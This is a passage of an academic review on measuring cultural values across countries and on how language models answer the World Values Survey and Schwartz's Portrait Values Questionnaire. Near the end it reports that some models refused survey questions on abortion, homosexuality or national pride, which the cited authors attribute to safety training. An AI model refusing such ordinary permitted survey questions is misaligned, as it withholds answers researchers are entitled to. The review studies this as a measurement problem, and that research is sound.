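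Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, take a position between the two camps. They agree that mechanical use of factor analysis can mislead, especially when the data violate its assumptions. They also warn that results can fit a theory and still be biased, and give the survey's choice index as one example.

### The arithmetic of closed scales

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, offer a different explanation for the failed tests. When a country's average is close to one end of the scale, answers have little room to vary, which limits how strongly they can correlate. Countries with very different averages will therefore have different loadings, even if people understand the questions the same way.

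The effect is easy to calculate for yes-or-no questions. If a share *p* of people say yes to one question and a larger share *q* to another, the highest possible correlation between the answers is

*r* max = √( *p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*)) )

Suppose 50% of people in one country accept homosexuality and 60% accept divorce, while in another country the figures are 2% and 20%. In both countries, everyone who accepts homosexuality also accepts divorce, so the two attitudes are linked as closely as these percentages allow. The correlation between them is 0.82 in the first country and 0.29 in the second.

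Meuleman, Zoltak and colleagues (2023) reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor analysis has methods for this problem. These methods assume that attitudes vary continuously and that people say yes once their attitude passes a threshold, which can differ between countries. Researchers then estimate the correlation between the underlying attitudes. This answers the argument in principle, but the estimates become unreliable when nearly all answers fall near one end of the scale. In a sample of 1,200, the 2% who accept homosexuality would be only 24 people.

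Both points apply to Sokolov's results. He tested the twelve questions with a method for ordered categories and treated nine of them as categorical, so the arithmetic of scales can't fully explain why the index failed. However, the approximate tests he preferred treated the ten-point answers as continuous and normally distributed, although in most countries these answers either cluster at 1 or have several peaks. He lists this as a limitation.

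In Pakistan, the loading for homosexuality went from 0.013 in Wave 4 to 1.125 in Wave 6. Pakistanis are unlikely to have changed their understanding of the question that much in about a decade. It is more plausible that few respondents chose answers above 1 in the earlier survey, or that the fieldwork was done differently.

Welzel and colleagues also claim that non-invariance does not matter for how a construct relates to outside variables. Meuleman and colleagues object that this reasoning is circular, because a correlation between national averages and, say, democracy is good evidence of validity only if the averages are comparable. They give two examples in which ignoring non-invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. Welzel and two co-authors answered both sets of critics in *Against the Mainstream* (2023).

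The circularity objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the size of the bias. A bias of half a point could reverse the order of two closely ranked countries without much affecting a correlation across 100 countries that differ by several points. The argument from prediction is therefore strongest for correlations across many different countries and weakest for small differences between particular ones. Sokolov's raw and adjusted country averages for choice fit this pattern. They correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 in Waves 3, 5 and 6 and at 0.82 in Wave 4, so the adjustment mostly preserved the overall order, but some countries changed places.

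### The Portrait Values Questionnaire in 49 groups

Schwartz's questionnaire is reflective by design, since each value is supposed to explain the ratings of its own portraits. Invariance tests therefore clearly apply to it. Schwartz and Cieciuch ran them on PVQ-RR answers from their 49 cultural groups, collected in 32 language versions. Native speakers translated the portraits and had their versions translated back into English, and Schwartz reviewed the results with them until he was satisfied.

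They measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when the portraits for a value correlate strongly with one another and when there are more of them. For *k* equally variable portraits with an average correlation of *r*,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The nineteen values had an average alpha of 0.70, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between portraits for the same value. Fifteen values exceeded 0.60, the threshold Schwartz and Cieciuch chose for such short scales, in at least 41 of the 49 groups. The other four did worse:

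| Value | Average alpha | Groups above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction of thought | 0.65 | 35 |
| Achievement | 0.60 | 27 |
| Personal security | 0.58 | 16 |
| Humility | 0.47 | 4 |

Alpha was above 0.70 everywhere for the four broad groups of values, with an average of 0.84. For the ten original values, it averaged 0.76 with the PVQ-RR, 0.64 with the PVQ-40 and 0.57 with the PVQ-21. Much of the PVQ-RR's advantage comes from its length. The PVQ-21 has two portraits per value, so an alpha of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.40 between them, only slightly below the correlation between portraits for the PVQ-RR's nineteen values. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026), a review that found 34 articles using Schwartz's instruments, also concludes that the PVQ versions performed best.

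The data matched the value circle well in most groups, but the circle was clearer in more developed societies. A group's score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, correlated at 0.48 with how well its map matched the pooled map on the second dimension. Development was also related to how well people distinguished achievement, control of resources and dominance over others. The model that separates these three values met all the criteria in only 22 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where life is insecure, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. They made the model fit in the other 27 groups by adding links between particular portraits, but they chose most of these links after looking at each group's data, so the improved fit is weak evidence for the model.

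Welzel and Inglehart similarly report that the four parts of their index are more coherent in more technologically advanced societies. They think this is because modernisation really changes how people think, while Sokolov thinks surveys just give more reliable results there. Either explanation could also apply to Schwartz's circle, and we can't tell which is right from correlations with national development.

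For the invariance tests, Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed each broad group of values separately. The table shows the CFI at each step.

| Group of values | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Openness to change | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| Conservation | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

They conclude that the first three groups of values meet the metric condition, though openness to change is just over the limit of 0.01. Self-enhancement failed the configural test on another index, and adding two links between portraits brought it only close to the metric threshold. All four clearly failed the test of scalar invariance. Researchers can therefore compare how benevolence or tradition relates to other variables across these cultural groups, but should be careful when doing so for power and achievement.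 They generally cannot justify comparing averages.

Schwartz and Cieciuch say that metric invariance also allows researchers to compare value hierarchies, the order in which each group ranks the nineteen values. Metric invariance doesn't fully justify this, because intercepts can still differ between groups and change the order of the values. The broad order can probably still be compared. The median group scored about 2.2 points higher on caring than on dominance over others, and only an enormous bias could reverse that. Caring and dependability were only 0.07 points apart, so their order in a particular country means little.

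### The shorter questionnaire in Europe

In 2008, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz tested the PVQ-21 on European Social Survey data from 20 countries, using the seven values that factor analysis can distinguish in the questionnaire. Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, report that the test found metric but not scalar invariance for these seven values. Correlations were therefore comparable across countries, but national averages might not be.

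Researchers had more success showing that averages are comparable when they used narrower sets of countries or looser tests. An experimental version of the 57-item questionnaire reached full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the nineteen values across most of the eight Westernised countries studied. Sokolov reports that Zercher and colleagues (2015) found universalism scores in the European Social Survey approximately comparable across countries and over time, and that Cieciuch and colleagues established approximate invariance for Schwartz's values more generally. Europeans may well be similar enough to compare their averages fairly, but that doesn't justify comparing Europe with, say, Ghana or the Philippines.

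### What survives for each instrument

| Comparison | World Values Survey | Portrait Values Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Order of values within a country | The index gives one score and has no such order | Broad order is safe, close ranks are not |
| Correlations with other variables | Supported for choice with approximate tests, disputed for the full index | Supported for most values, doubtful for power and achievement |
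| Order of countries | Broad order is fairly safe for choice | Not established across the 49 groups |
| National averages | Approximately comparable for choice, with exceptions in some Muslim countries | Not comparable across the 49 groups, possible within smaller sets |

The PVQ appears to have the better record, but its tests were easier in two ways. Schwartz and Cieciuch never tested all nineteen values in a single model, whereas Sokolov required twelve questions to fit four parts and the four parts to fit one index. Many of the PVQ samples were also young people, often students, who probably resemble one another more than whole national populations do. On the other hand, the support for comparing averages on choice comes from an approximate test that Schwartz and Cieciuch did not run on their 49 groups, though they mention that it might succeed where the strict test failed.

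A fair comparison of the two instruments would need the same people to answer both and the same tests for each. The ten portraits in Waves 5 and 6 of the World Values Survey can't provide this comparison, because they measure each value with a single question, so researchers have to assume invariance and can't test it.

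## What language models answer on the World Values Survey

The multilingual language models that researchers first tested on the WVS could fill in a missing word but not follow instructions, so the questions had to become incomplete sentences. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, wrote 238 of these, in which the missing word might be "important" or "unimportant". Software translated them into 13 languages, each with most of its speakers in one country. For three models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R), they then compared the probabilities of the two words:

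score = log *p*(word for the top of the scale) − log *p*(word for the bottom)

If the models had learned national differences in values, countries with high model scores should also have high averages in the survey. Across eleven subject areas and three models, the rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate match. But nine of the 33 correlations were negative, and results often differed between models.

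A year later, Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used direct questions from the WVS and Pew's Global Attitudes surveys. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024), the answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming a country in the prompt made the answers more like those of people there, but the answers could also reflect stereotypes.

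Kazemi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 94 WVS questions as a citizen of a given country, in one of that country's languages, for 21 country-language pairs. A language's share of the world's websites accounted for 44% of the variance in the model's performance. Errors were more than five times as common for the languages with the fewest websites as for those with the most.

Their definition of an error may exaggerate this contrast. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the human average by at least half of that average. Where people average 2 on a ten-point question, an answer of 3 is wrong, but where they average 8, an answer of 5 is right. On questions about what is justifiable, this rule allows much less error for countries where most people say "never".

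### Five GPT models on the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* covers five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Tao and colleagues first asked the models the ten questions without naming a country, at a temperature of zero, and placed the answers on the map using the means, standard deviations and component weights from the human data. Each model's position is an average over ten wordings of the prompt, except for GPT-3's, which is based on one wording because OpenAI withdrew the model before the researchers could try others.

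On the cultural map, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra. GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands (0.21), GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24), and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). These four models were all farthest from Jordan, at distances between 4.10 and 5.14. All five models were on the self-expression side of the map. Their positions between traditional and secular-rational values varied more, with no trend over time.

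The map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so very different sets of answers can end up in the same place. GPT-4o's position near Finland therefore doesn't mean that it answers like a Finn. For example, a model could report more happiness and less trust than the average Finn, and the two differences would partly cancel out.

Tao and colleagues then named a country in the prompt and measured the distance to its real position.

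| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country in the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but raised it from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. The results for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland were about as bad as Finland's. GPT-4o imitated Finns poorly when prompted to, so accurate imitation does not explain why its default answers were close to Finland's.

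### How much depends on the prompt

Tao and colleagues used ten nearly synonymous wordings, such as "an average person" and "a typical individual". Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the study with twelve models and also varied the tone. Their friendly prompts asked for honest thoughts, and their combative ones demanded a direct and decisive answer. Each model answered every question under 30 prompts, made up of ten wordings in each of three tones. It also answered each question ten times under a single prompt, to measure random variation. They compared the models with the 88 countries that had complete data on all ten questions.

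For each model *m* and question *q*, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(*m*, *q*) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the ten repeated answers, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. On abortion, GPT-4o's answers varied by 1.03 across repetitions and 0.98 across prompts, while the models' averages varied by 1.46, so the ratio is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46 = 1.38. Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as too noisy to interpret.

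| Model | Self-expression (*x*) | Secular-rational (*y*) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| AceGPT-7B | None | None | 4 of 9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | None | 4 of 8 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
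| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |

Of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers, 49 had a ratio above 1. AceGPT and Llama have no position because they refused to answer some questions.

A weakness of this ratio is that its "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. When models agree with one another, the denominator shrinks and the ratio rises, however steady each model is. Yi-6B's answers varied less on abortion (1.48 and 1.37) than on homosexuality (1.95 and 1.54), but its ratio is higher for abortion (1.95 against 1.62) because the twelve models disagreed less about it. If every model gave almost the same answer, nearly all would fail the test, even though such agreement would support the claim that models in general resemble Protestant Europe. The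 ratio is a fair test of whether two models differ, but a test of whether a model is closer to Finland than to Jordan should use the spread between countries as the denominator.

The count of 49 also depends on adding the two kinds of noise, σ_seed and σ_prompt. Independent sources of variation normally combine as √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is smaller than their sum. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper limit. Based on their published standard deviations, about a dozen of the 49 pairs drop below 1 with the usual formula. OpenAI's models also answered at their default temperature throughout, so their variation across prompts already includes some random variation, and adding σ_seed counts it again. The formula undercounts random variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where it is zero only because of how the researchers ran the model.

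A high ratio describes single answers, and averaging them across prompts removes much of the noise. Claude's answers to the God question had a standard deviation of 1.78 across the 30 prompts. If the prompts were like independent draws, the average of all 30 answers would have a standard error of 1.78 / √30, or about 0.32.

Averaging over prompts doesn't remove an error that all the prompts share, so the effect of tone is more worrying. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries in the earlier study. On average, both friendly and combative prompts pushed models towards self-expression and secular-rational values. The effect varies a lot between models, and Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

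The size of these shifts may partly reflect how Nguyen and Ahmad drew the map. They describe standardising national averages, whereas Tao and colleagues standardised individual answers. National averages vary much less than individual answers do, so standardising them makes any one answer look more extreme. Suppose 25% of people across countries say most people can be trusted, and national figures have a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A model that gives this answer is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean if national averages are standardised, but only 1.7 if individual answers are. This could also help explain why two of the Qwen models score so high on the secular-rational axis.

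All ten models with a position, including four from Chinese developers, were on the self-expression side. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore doubt that training data explain the pattern and suspect the survey method instead. The evidence for that is thin, because they asked every question in English and don't break down the Chinese models' training data. But the lean towards self-expression is the only finding that has held across every change of model and prompt so far.

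### Averages that match and correlations that don't

Libovický compared answers to his 143 reworded questions with national averages instead of using the map. He tested four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so his results may not apply to the much larger models that most people use.

Sampling brought every model's answers closer to the American averages than greedy decoding did. With sampling, reasoning before answering reduced Mistral's mean squared difference from 0.041 to 0.022 and Llama 3's from 0.073 to 0.059, but raised that of EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, from 0.059 to 0.125. Libovický still recommends reasoning, partly because it is closer to how people use chatbots.

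A small difference in averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because random answers average out at the middle of each scale. If national averages were typically 0.2 from the middle, a model answering at random would score 0.04, which is better than seven of the eight results for American data with sampling.

Libovický therefore also checked whether a model's answers go together in the way that people's do. Americans who want religion to play a larger role in society may also tend to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for the human data and across runs for the models. Each run went through the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones. The *self-correlation distance* measures how much two tables of correlations differ:

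distance = √( Σ (*r*ᵢⱼ in one table − *r*ᵢⱼ in the other)² )

A table for 143 questions would normally give much larger numbers, so the published distances must have been scaled further, and only comparisons between them are meaningful. The self-correlation distances between pairs of the six countries Libovický used range from 0.64 (China and Germany) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). Mistral, with reasoning and sampling, had the average answers closest to the American ones, and the difference was within the range found between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance from the Americans was 1.62, far more than the distance between any two of the countries. Its answers were also much more strongly correlated with one another than Americans' answers were. Libovický concludes that models' sets of opinions are too tidy, with one answer predicting the others too well.

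This is good evidence that, at least for these models, matching people's average answers does not make a model a realistic sample of people. But the claim that models are always further from people than people are from each other is too strong. Llama 3's distance from the Chinese data was 0.93 when it answered in English without reasoning, and Qwen's was 0.94 with reasoning, both inside the human range. These similarities may not be real, because correlations between answers are weak in both the Chinese data and Llama's answers, and two tables of numbers near zero will be close whatever pattern they contain. The American table has the strongest correlations of the six, which makes it the hardest to match.

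### Asking newer models about a country

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on how a prompt refers to a country. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 WVS questions in seven languages, for thirteen countries. One prompt used the local language without naming a country. With Jordan, for instance, the others added "I am from Jordan", "Answer as if you are from Jordan", or "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

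The table shows how much each prompt reduced the gap between the model's answers and the spread of human answers, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The gap is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number in the table means that the answers moved away from the human ones.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if…" | "How would someone…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
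| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which the three ways of naming a country worked equally well. This suggests that role-play, which most studies have used, understates how much information models contain about other countries. Translating the question had almost no effect.

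The gap can't reach zero, because the model gave one answer and the public gave many. If people divide 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% over four ordered options, the best possible single answer still has a gap of 0.23. So although even the best improvement looks small, with GPT-5.4's gap falling only from 0.343 to 0.270, the remaining gap may contain little real error.

The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for questions about religion. They were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, where GPT-5.4 improved by 0.010 to 0.025 and Qwen got worse. Questions about trust in institutions remained hard, and GPT-5.4 did not reproduce the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models can reproduce large, well-known contrasts between countries but not finer ones, which fits GPT-4o's results for Finland.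 Models made for a particular language did no better. On the Arabic questions, the answers from Jais, an Arabic model, moved away from the human answers when it was asked for a prediction (−0.022), while GPT-5.4's answers moved closer (0.114).

Telling the models "I am from Jordan" changed their answers, even though it doesn't ask for a Jordanian answer, and often didn't bring them closer to those of Jordanians. Some of this change may be random, because the researchers asked each question only once per prompt, and Nguyen and Ahmad found that answers can change even when the prompt stays the same.

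### Predicting individual respondents

A model that gets national averages right might still predict individuals' answers poorly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement of real WVS respondents from 63 countries, and had the models predict each person's answers to 16 questions. Their baseline was a lookup table, built from half of the survey data, that returns the most common answer among people with the same characteristics.

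The table was right 38.8% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 27.7% of the time when it gave a probability for every option and the researchers took the highest. When the models had to pick one answer, they were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time.

Counting only exact matches understates how close the models came, since most of the questions have ten options. On average, the best model was off by 1.83 points and the table by 1.74. The table had the advantage of containing tens of thousands of WVS respondents' answers to the same questions, and nobody could build one for a question that no survey has asked. The result still weakens the case for replacing respondents with a model on topics that surveys already cover.

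Chen and colleagues also found that the models exaggerated differences between groups. They measured the share of the variance in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between groups / total variance

This share was higher in Sonnet's single answers than in the human data for 31 of 32 combinations of question and grouping, which is more than chance would explain. For example, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether government should provide for everyone, but the model's answers differed by 74 points.

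The task itself causes part of this exaggeration. A model that always gives the most likely answer for a type of person removes the disagreement within each group, as the lookup table would, so group membership explains more of the remaining variation. The prompts that asked for probabilities are better evidence because they leave room for disagreement. Sonnet still exaggerated on those prompts in 26 of 28 combinations, and the typical excess was almost as large (0.103, compared with 0.107).

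Reversing the order of the answer options changed 14.3% of Sonnet's predictions on WVS questions and 22.6% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

### Questions that presuppose a life

Three of the five indicators on the axis from survival to self-expression are happiness, trust in other people and signing petitions. A language model has never signed a petition or trusted a stranger with money, so it has no such experience to report. Researchers have dealt with this problem in four ways, each with a drawback.

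Researchers can tell the model to imagine being a person, as Tao and colleagues did, but its answer to "Have you signed a petition?" is then only a guess about people in general.

Researchers can drop some questions from the survey. Wedgwood and colleagues left out questions about happiness, life satisfaction, health and trust in family, and Kazemi and colleagues left out those about happiness, well-being and trust in neighbours. This is the cleanest solution for comparing individual answers, but it makes the cultural map impossible to calculate.

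Researchers can reword the questions, as Libovický did, but Nguyen and Ahmad found by accident that rewording can make a question noisier. AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text, sometimes refused to say how important God was in its life, so they first asked all the models about "the role of God" instead. This version was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to the survey's own wording, the ratio fell to 0.95, but AceGPT's refusals returned.

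Finally, researchers can have the model answer as a fictional person. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) generated 93,312 personas from every combination of ten characteristics, including happiness, trust and national pride, and had a model answer the map's questions as each of them. Very happy and trusting personas were concentrated at the self-expression end, and unhappy and distrustful ones at the survival end. This was almost bound to happen, because the descriptions contained the answers to some of the questions. Without a persona, the same model was in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, like most of the other models.

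Refusals cause a related problem. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on abortion and homosexuality under all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts, and AceGPT refused the one on national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the refusals to safety training, which teaches models to avoid contested topics. This is plausible for Llama, but AceGPT's refusal was reasonable because the question read "How proud are you to be your nationality?" and the prompt had not given the model a nationality. When the researchers sampled at a higher temperature, however, Llama answered the homosexuality question in three of ten runs, and AceGPT answered the national pride question in five.

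Leaving refusals out can distort a comparison between models. Gemini improved the most in Wedgwood and colleagues' study, just ahead of GPT-5.4, but it gave usable answers to only 79.0% of the prediction prompts, against GPT-5.4's 96.7%. Many of its refusals were in Arabic, the language of some of the countries where the other models gained most. In Tao and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-turbo has no position for Libya because it refused to answer the homosexuality question as a Libyan under any of the ten wordings.

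Welzel's index of emancipative values would avoid some of these difficulties, because it leaves out happiness, trust and petitions. A model can also answer the index's question about whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl without pretending to have children. But the questions on national aims still assume that the respondent has a country, and those on abortion and homosexuality would still lead to refusals.

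## What language models answer on the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Refusals are less of a problem with the PVQ than with the World Values Survey. Rozen and colleagues got complete sets of scores from six models under almost every prompt they tried. Interpreting the scores is harder, because the PVQ asks a model how much it resembles the person described in each item.

### The usual profile

Researchers began giving these items to models before ChatGPT existed. According to Rozen and colleagues, in 2022 Miotto and two co-authors gave GPT-3 the Human Values Scale (the European Social Survey's short version of the PVQ) and studied how temperature changed its answers.

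Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023 (*Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, 2024). They gave each model the PVQ-RR ten times and compared the averages with Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. All four models put more weight than people do on universalism and self-direction, and less on achievement, power and security. The models' profiles differed enough for a statistical procedure to tell them apart.

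The reported reliability, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was good, and a second wording of the prompt gave very similar answers. But Cronbach's alpha was designed for differences between people, and ten runs of one model differ only because of random sampling. The prompt also changed the question by telling each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style and asking how well each portrait matched the style they wanted. A model could answer that from text about its developer in its training data, even if the developer had failed to produce the intended personality.

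Later studies agree on part of this profile. Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach (2025), in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Research: Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to models including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. The models generally emphasised universalism and other prosocial values, but differed on benevolence, self-direction and following rules.

Findings on conservation values are less consistent. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that studies find models favour conformity and security as well as universalism and benevolence, and it cites Hadar-Shoval and colleagues among others. Yet the four models in Hadar-Shoval and colleagues' study gave security less weight than people do. Both statements can be true, since a model can rank security fairly high among its own values and still score below the human average. The review also reports that larger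 models, and those with more safety training, generally score higher on socially desirable values.

### Six models and five prompts

The most thorough experiment is by Rozen and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. All are now several generations old. They gave each model the PVQ-RR 300 times with each of five prompts, and did everything at temperatures of 0 and 0.7:

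- **Plain.** The questionnaire's instructions, with nothing about who is answering.
- **Named value.** The same instructions plus "Answer as a person that is" and a short description of one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Rozen and colleagues call this a *value anchor*.
- **Demographic.** An age, gender, occupation and hobby, drawn at random.
- **Written persona.** Two or three sentences about a fictional person, which the model had written itself.
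- **Name only.** A title and surname.

They centred the scores, ranked the nineteen values and compared the ranking with the human ranking. Many combinations of model and prompt had a rank correlation above 0.8, where 1 would be an identical order. When the prompt named a value, the correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.85. The ranking in their human data correlates at 0.79 with the ranking in the European Social Survey's representative samples, so these models are about as close to the human benchmark as another set of human data is.

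The plain prompt gave a very different result for GPT-4. Following rules ranked first, compared with 16th among people, and caring for close others ranked 18th, compared with first among people.

Models' scores can also differ consistently from the human benchmark even when the rank correlation is high. The table compares the benchmark with the models' centred scores at temperature 0 when the prompt named a value. The figures come from the rankings in an earlier version of the paper.

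| Value | People | Lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.79 | 0.74 to 1.57 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.37 | 0.90 to 1.93 |
| Security: personal | 0.28 | −0.87 to 0.62 |
| Hedonism | 0.23 | −0.61 to 0.04 |
| Face | 0.05 | −1.01 to −0.24 |
| Universalism: nature | −0.10 | 0.01 to 1.17 |
| Power: dominance | −1.40 | −2.30 to −1.72 |

All six models gave more weight to tolerance and nature than people do, and less to pleasure, public image and dominance. Four of them ranked tolerance first, while people rank it sixth. The prompts named each value in turn, including the two kinds of power, so these averages are not simply a result of which value a prompt named. However, the prompts lean slightly towards self-transcendence, since five of the nineteen values are kinds of benevolence or universalism and only two are kinds of power.

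### Why the plain prompt gives no population

Schwartz's value circle is a pattern in the correlations between values across respondents, so averages can't show whether a model's answers form it. Rozen and colleagues treated the 300 runs of each prompt as 300 respondents, mapped the correlations with multidimensional scaling, and rotated each map to fit the human one. They then summed the squared distances between matching points, so a lower total means a closer match. The table gives this total at temperature 0 and then at 0.7.

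| Model | Plain | Named value | Demographic | Written persona | Name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
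| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | None / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

The paper also reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the human maps and the named-value maps. These equal √(1 − distance), which implies the usual scaling, where 0 means the same shape and 1 means no resemblance. On that scale, if one map has *n* points scattered at random, its average distance from a circle is roughly

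1 − 3 / (2(*n* − 1))

For nineteen values, this is 0.92, the same as GPT-4's result with the plain prompt at temperature 0. Only about one in twenty random maps has a distance below 0.80, so Gemini's 0.87 is no better than chance either. Even a distance of 0.6 isn't good evidence of a circle, because a map with only two clumps, one for each half of the circle, would also have a distance of about 0.6.

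The plain prompt fails because it introduces no differences in values between runs. People's answers correlate because people differ in what they care about. Someone who cares a lot about security, for example, tends to rate most of the security portraits highly, and conformity portraits too. Under the plain prompt, the model receives the same text 300 times, apart from male and female versions of the portraits, so at temperature 0 the runs are nearly identical. Some of Gemma 2 27B's scores did not vary at all, so their correlations could not be calculated.

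A higher temperature adds variation, but most of it may be noise in individual ratings. Drawing a 5 instead of a 4 for one security portrait doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer to the next one. Rozen and colleagues found that plain prompts produced either very little variation or inconsistent answers to portraits of the same value. In the earlier version of their paper, they concluded that models "cannot be treated as 'individuals' holding a coherent set of value priorities".

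That conclusion is partly right. One person who filled in the PVQ 300 times in an afternoon wouldn't produce Schwartz's circle of values either. Failing this test therefore shows that 300 runs of a model can't stand in for 300 people, but not that the model lacks a coherent profile. Inconsistent answers to portraits of the same value are better evidence that a model's profile is incoherent.

### How naming one value produces a circle

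When a prompt named one value, the models raised their ratings for that value and its neighbours on Schwartz's circle, and lowered them for values on the opposite side. Rozen and colleagues measured this by setting the named value's score to zero in each run, ordering the other scores by distance around the circle, and averaging over all nineteen named values. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the averages followed a sine curve, highest at the named value and lowest about halfway round.

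Averaging this way removes any general preference for particular values, because each value appears once at each distance. What remains is the effect of distance from the named value. A simple model of a single score is therefore

*s*ⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *A* cos(θⱼ − θₐ) + noise

Here *s*ⱼ is the score for value *j*, *m*ⱼ is the language model's average score for it, θⱼ is its angle on the circle, θₐ is the angle of the named value, and *A* is the strength of the effect. If the named values are evenly spaced, the correlation between values *j* and *k* across runs is

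*r*ⱼₖ = cos(θⱼ − θₖ) × *A*² / (*A*² + 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Neighbours among nineteen values are about 19 degrees apart, so without noise they would correlate at 0.95. Values nine steps apart would correlate at −0.99. Noise shrinks all the correlations by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so the map is still a circle. With the plain prompt, *A* is zero and only noise is left.

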